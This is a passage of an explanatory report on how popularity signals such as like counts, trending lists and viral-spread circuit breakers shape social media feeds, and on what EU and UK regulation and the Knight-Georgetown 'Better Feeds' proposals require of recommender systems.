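After more than two years, Instagram (2021) reported that hiding like counts was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others", partly because people use them to see what is popular. It kept the counts visible by default and let users turn them off. Adam Mosseri told reporters that the change had affected people's feelings and their use of the app less than the company expected. Bloomberg News' *Instagram will let users hide likes. Follower counts are staying* reports that some people used the app more after hiding likes, while others became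 less active. These results cover mood and time spent but don't show whether hiding the counts changed which posts got likes.

In *How many others have shared this?*, Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of showing like and share counts on social media posts. They gave 628 Americans an imitation feed of 120 posts and randomly chose who would see the counts. They drew new fake counts for each participant, so a high count gave no information about the post.

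Participants were more likely to share posts with high share counts. The paper's regression puts the sharing rate at about 5.4% for posts showing no earlier shares and 7.1% for posts showing ten. People who saw counts did not share significantly more news overall, so the counts seem mainly to have redirected sharing towards posts that looked popular. Counts also made it harder to predict a post's success from features such as how surprising or informative it was.

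However, hiding the counts would have weakened participants' tendency to share true news more often than false news. The gap was about 2.6 percentage points with counts and about one point without them. Epstein and colleagues suggest that counts may make people more attentive. The sharing was hypothetical, and a typical post showed only about 20 likes. The experiment measured how people react to counts, but their reactions did not change the counts, so it could not test whether posts would build up a lead.

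There is also some indirect evidence from sales. *What Influences Influencers?* (Ramaprasad and Choi, 2022) found that influencers' weekly sales rose after a change that hid popularity signals, but rose less for those with more followers. This fits the idea that visible counts favour accounts that are already popular.

Hiding a count may change how people behave, but a ranking that still uses the count keeps the leading items where most people look. Lerman and Hogg's participants never saw vote totals, yet sorting by those totals still made an early order persist. Two years after Instagram's trial ended, Mosseri still listed likes among the signals that rank its Explore page.

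X's change in June 2024 had even less to do with popularity, because it hid who had liked a post but not how many people had. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) compared likes and reposts for 1,045 accounts, including politicians, extremists and singers, and found that people did not become more willing to like posts that could embarrass them.

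### Removing the trending list

A trending list is a popularity ranking that everyone in a region can see. Its effect is hard to measure because topics usually trend because of events that people would have posted about anyway. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by studying hashtags that organised groups had pushed onto Twitter's list. In Turkey, attackers used hijacked accounts to post hashtags and deleted the posts within seconds. In India, volunteers for the governing party, the BJP, posted pre-written tweets at an agreed time.

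The researchers removed the organisers' own tweets and accounted for users who could have seen the hashtag from someone they followed. Appearing on the list increased new tweets by 60% to 130% within five minutes, but this was only about one extra tweet a minute. Many of the Turkish hashtags were adverts for things like gambling sites, so the effect could be larger for topics people care about.

The list also helped new and less popular users find topics from outside their own networks. Removing it would therefore weaken one feedback loop but also eliminate a way to discover topics.

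YouTube removed its Trending page in July 2025 and pointed users to its charts and personalised recommendations, according to Android Authority's *YouTube is killing its Trending page a decade after its debut* (2025). Goncalves and Ng describe the page in *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022–2025)* as a rare public record of what a platform promoted to everyone. Personalised recommendations can also favour popular videos, so the change may have made the feedback loop harder to observe without weakening it.

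### Slowing down a post that spreads fast

A "circuit breaker" pauses recommendations of a post while reviewers check it, but doesn't delete the post. The platform sets the trigger, such as the post being shared a certain number of times within an hour. Stock exchanges use a similar rule to halt trading after a sharp fall in prices.

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) estimated the effect with a model based on the spread of infectious disease. In the model, a topic becomes more viral when accounts with many followers post about it, and less viral as time passes. The researchers fitted the model to 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of misinformation about the 2020 US election, then simulated what different measures would have done.

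| Simulated measure | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Stop all posts on the topic after 30 minutes | 94% |
| Stop all posts on the topic after four hours | 56% |
| Circuit breaker: cut virality by 10% after four hours | 45% |
| Reduce everyone's sharing by 10% from the start | 26% |
| Reduce everyone's sharing by 20% from the start | 40% |

Small reductions in sharing have large effects because they compound. If each round of sharing produces 1.2 times as many posts as the one before, the tenth round is 6.2 times as large as the starting point. If everyone shares 10% less, the multiplier falls to 1.08 and the tenth round is only 2.2 times as large. Bak-Coleman and colleagues were considering prompts that ask people to think about accuracy, but a limit on resharing could work the same way. WhatsApp, for example, caps the number of chats to which a user can forward a message at once.

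The circuit breaker's 45% reduction is harder to apply to a real platform. "Virality" is a hidden quantity in the model, so cutting it by 10% is not the same as cutting shares by 10%, and a platform would have to find out how much its own measures reduce virality. The 45% also assumes that the platform catches every burst. If it caught only one in five, and those bursts were typical, the total would fall by about 9%.

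The researchers also simulated a modest combination of measures, including a 10% reduction in sharing, some account bans and circuit breakers for 5% of the content. Together these reduced posts by 53%, but the circuit breakers can't have contributed much, because they covered so little content.

The main objection to circuit breakers is that they delay legitimate news. The simulation included only stories that analysts had already identified as misleading, whereas a trigger based on speed would also catch election results and flood warnings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 fast-spreading posts are false. Slowing all of them would delay 950 legitimate posts. If the platform first screens for suspicious posts, and the screen flags 80% of the false posts and 10% of the legitimate ones, the breaker would slow 40 false posts and 95 legitimate ones.

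A delay of a few hours can do a lot of damage. By the formula Wu and Huberman fitted to Digg, a news story had only about 3% of its novelty left after four hours. Slowing a post does less damage than pausing it, but the effect compounds for true stories as well as false ones. A platform could exempt established news outlets, though this would give them a further advantage over unknown ones.

The UK is adopting a narrower measure. Ofcom, the communications regulator, tells platforms to prepare for surges of illegal content during events such as riots or terrorist attacks (*Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis*, 2026). Platforms should set up a temporary response team and review its decisions afterwards. The rules still needed to go through Parliament when Ofcom announced them in June. Because they apply only to illegal content in a crisis, they pose less risk to ordinary news,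 but they don't address ordinary popularity loops.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't limit how much weight a ranking can give to popularity. It mostly requires platforms to explain their rankings and check them for harm:

- Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why.
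- Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights.
- Article 37 requires independent audits of these platforms.
- Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict a user's interests.

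A platform could try to satisfy Article 27 by listing popularity as a factor without giving its weight. In Davidson and Ye's simulation, virality weights of 0.2 and 0.8 led to completely different outcomes, but the same description would fit both. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's policy brief *Better Feeds* (2025) reports that the first audits revealed large differences in how platforms interpreted the rules, and recommends treating the actual inputs and weights as the "main parameters".

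The audits vary in quality. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes how the accounting firm EY changed the settings on YouTube and checked that the recommendations changed too. This test can show that a setting works, but not whether it makes exposure more or less equal. The audit reports for Facebook and Instagram describe nearly identical methods and conclusions, although the two platforms have different users.

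Recent enforcement has focused on harms other than popularity loops. Luxembourg Centre for European Law's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) discusses preliminary findings from February against TikTok's "addictive design", which includes infinite scrolling and highly personalised feeds. In July, the European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) criticised how TikTok protects minors' accounts, including a setting that allows videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to appear in any user's For You feed. Neither finding was a final decision. The investigation of TikTok that followed Romania's annulled election comes closest to addressing popularity loops, because it concerns manipulation of the recommender system.

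In the UK, Ofcom (2026) stepped up its scrutiny of TikTok and YouTube in May because they had not set out how they would make their feeds safe for children. It has also proposed keeping illegal content out of recommended feeds, according to the law firm Bates Wells. China has required platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations since March 2022. In the US, members of Congress have proposed a similar option in the Filter Bubble Transparency Act.

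### What replaces a personalised feed?

A system that can't use a person's history has to order items in some other way, and a count of everyone's likes is an obvious substitute. In August 2023, TikTok announced that Europeans could turn off personalisation. Their For You and LIVE feeds would then show locally relevant and globally popular videos, and their search results would show popular content from their region.

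A law meant to give users more control can therefore lead them to a feed that depends more on popularity. Spotify's podcast test suggests that such a feed concentrates attention.

The effect on the whole platform depends on how many users switch to the popular feed. Suppose one hit makes up 1% of what users see in the personalised feed and 10% in the popular one. If 2% of users switch, the hit's overall share rises to only 1.18%. If half of them switch, it rises to 5.5%, and the extra likes can then raise its popularity further. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes existing feed controls as limited and underused, so the effect is probably small today. It would be much larger if a law made the popular feed the default.

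A feed without profiling can be chronological instead of ranked by popularity, as TikTok's Following and Friends feeds are when personalisation is off. In Morini and colleagues' simulation, a newest-first feed divided exposure among creators far more equally than a popularity ranking did. But chronological feeds reward people for posting constantly, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that they can encourage spam-like behaviour. It suggests that feeds without profiling should instead show what users in general find valuable in the long run. Such a ranking would reward long-term value, but everyone could still receive the same few items, and there would be little evidence that an item few people have seen is valuable.

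### The Knight-Georgetown recommendations

This suggestion is part of a broader plan in *Better Feeds*, the main report behind the EU brief, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute published in March 2025. *Better Feeds*, written by experts in research, technology and policy, argues that today's feeds and chronological ones are not the only options, and that platforms should design feeds for users' long-term benefit instead of short-term engagement. Platforms have tried some of its proposals much more than others.

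| Proposal | What platforms have done |
|---|---|
| Publish the inputs and weights used in ranking | X has published much of its code, but not everything needed to reproduce its feed |
| Let users choose between feeds | The largest platforms must offer a version without profiling in the EU; Bluesky users can build their own feeds with tools such as Graze and SkyFeed |
| Design feeds for long-term value | Pinterest uses surveys to evaluate new models, but few platforms use survey answers directly in ranking |
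| Publish samples of the most widely spread posts and of typical sessions | Most platforms release very little detailed data, and several have cut back access |
| Test changes for at least 12 months and publish the results | Most platforms run no tests longer than three months |

Some of the newer feeds the institute highlights could weaken a popularity loop, but others could preserve one. Sparkable, a small non-profit network, promotes posts that get high ratings from people who have disagreed in the past, so likes from one like-minded group aren't enough to promote a post. Sill, a news aggregator, ranks links by how many people in a user's network have shared them. That count is also a popularity signal, although the institute presents it as a way to rank by quality. In Morini and colleagues' simulation, ranking by reactions within each user's network mostly benefited the best-connected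 creators.

Most live experiments end before a feedback loop has had much time to build up. Under the proposal for year-long tests, a platform would keep a "holdout" group of users on the old design for at least 12 months and compare them with everyone else. This could reveal delayed effects. For example, sending fewer annoying notifications might reduce use at first but make people more likely to stay. Such tests would be hard for small platforms to run, because they have few users to spare.

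A year-long live test, like a shorter one, can underestimate a popularity loop if both groups share the same popularity counts. To avoid this, the platform would have to calculate popularity separately for the holdout group. It would also have to report how each ranking divided exposure among items, not only how satisfied users were. The institute's core recommendations include neither step.
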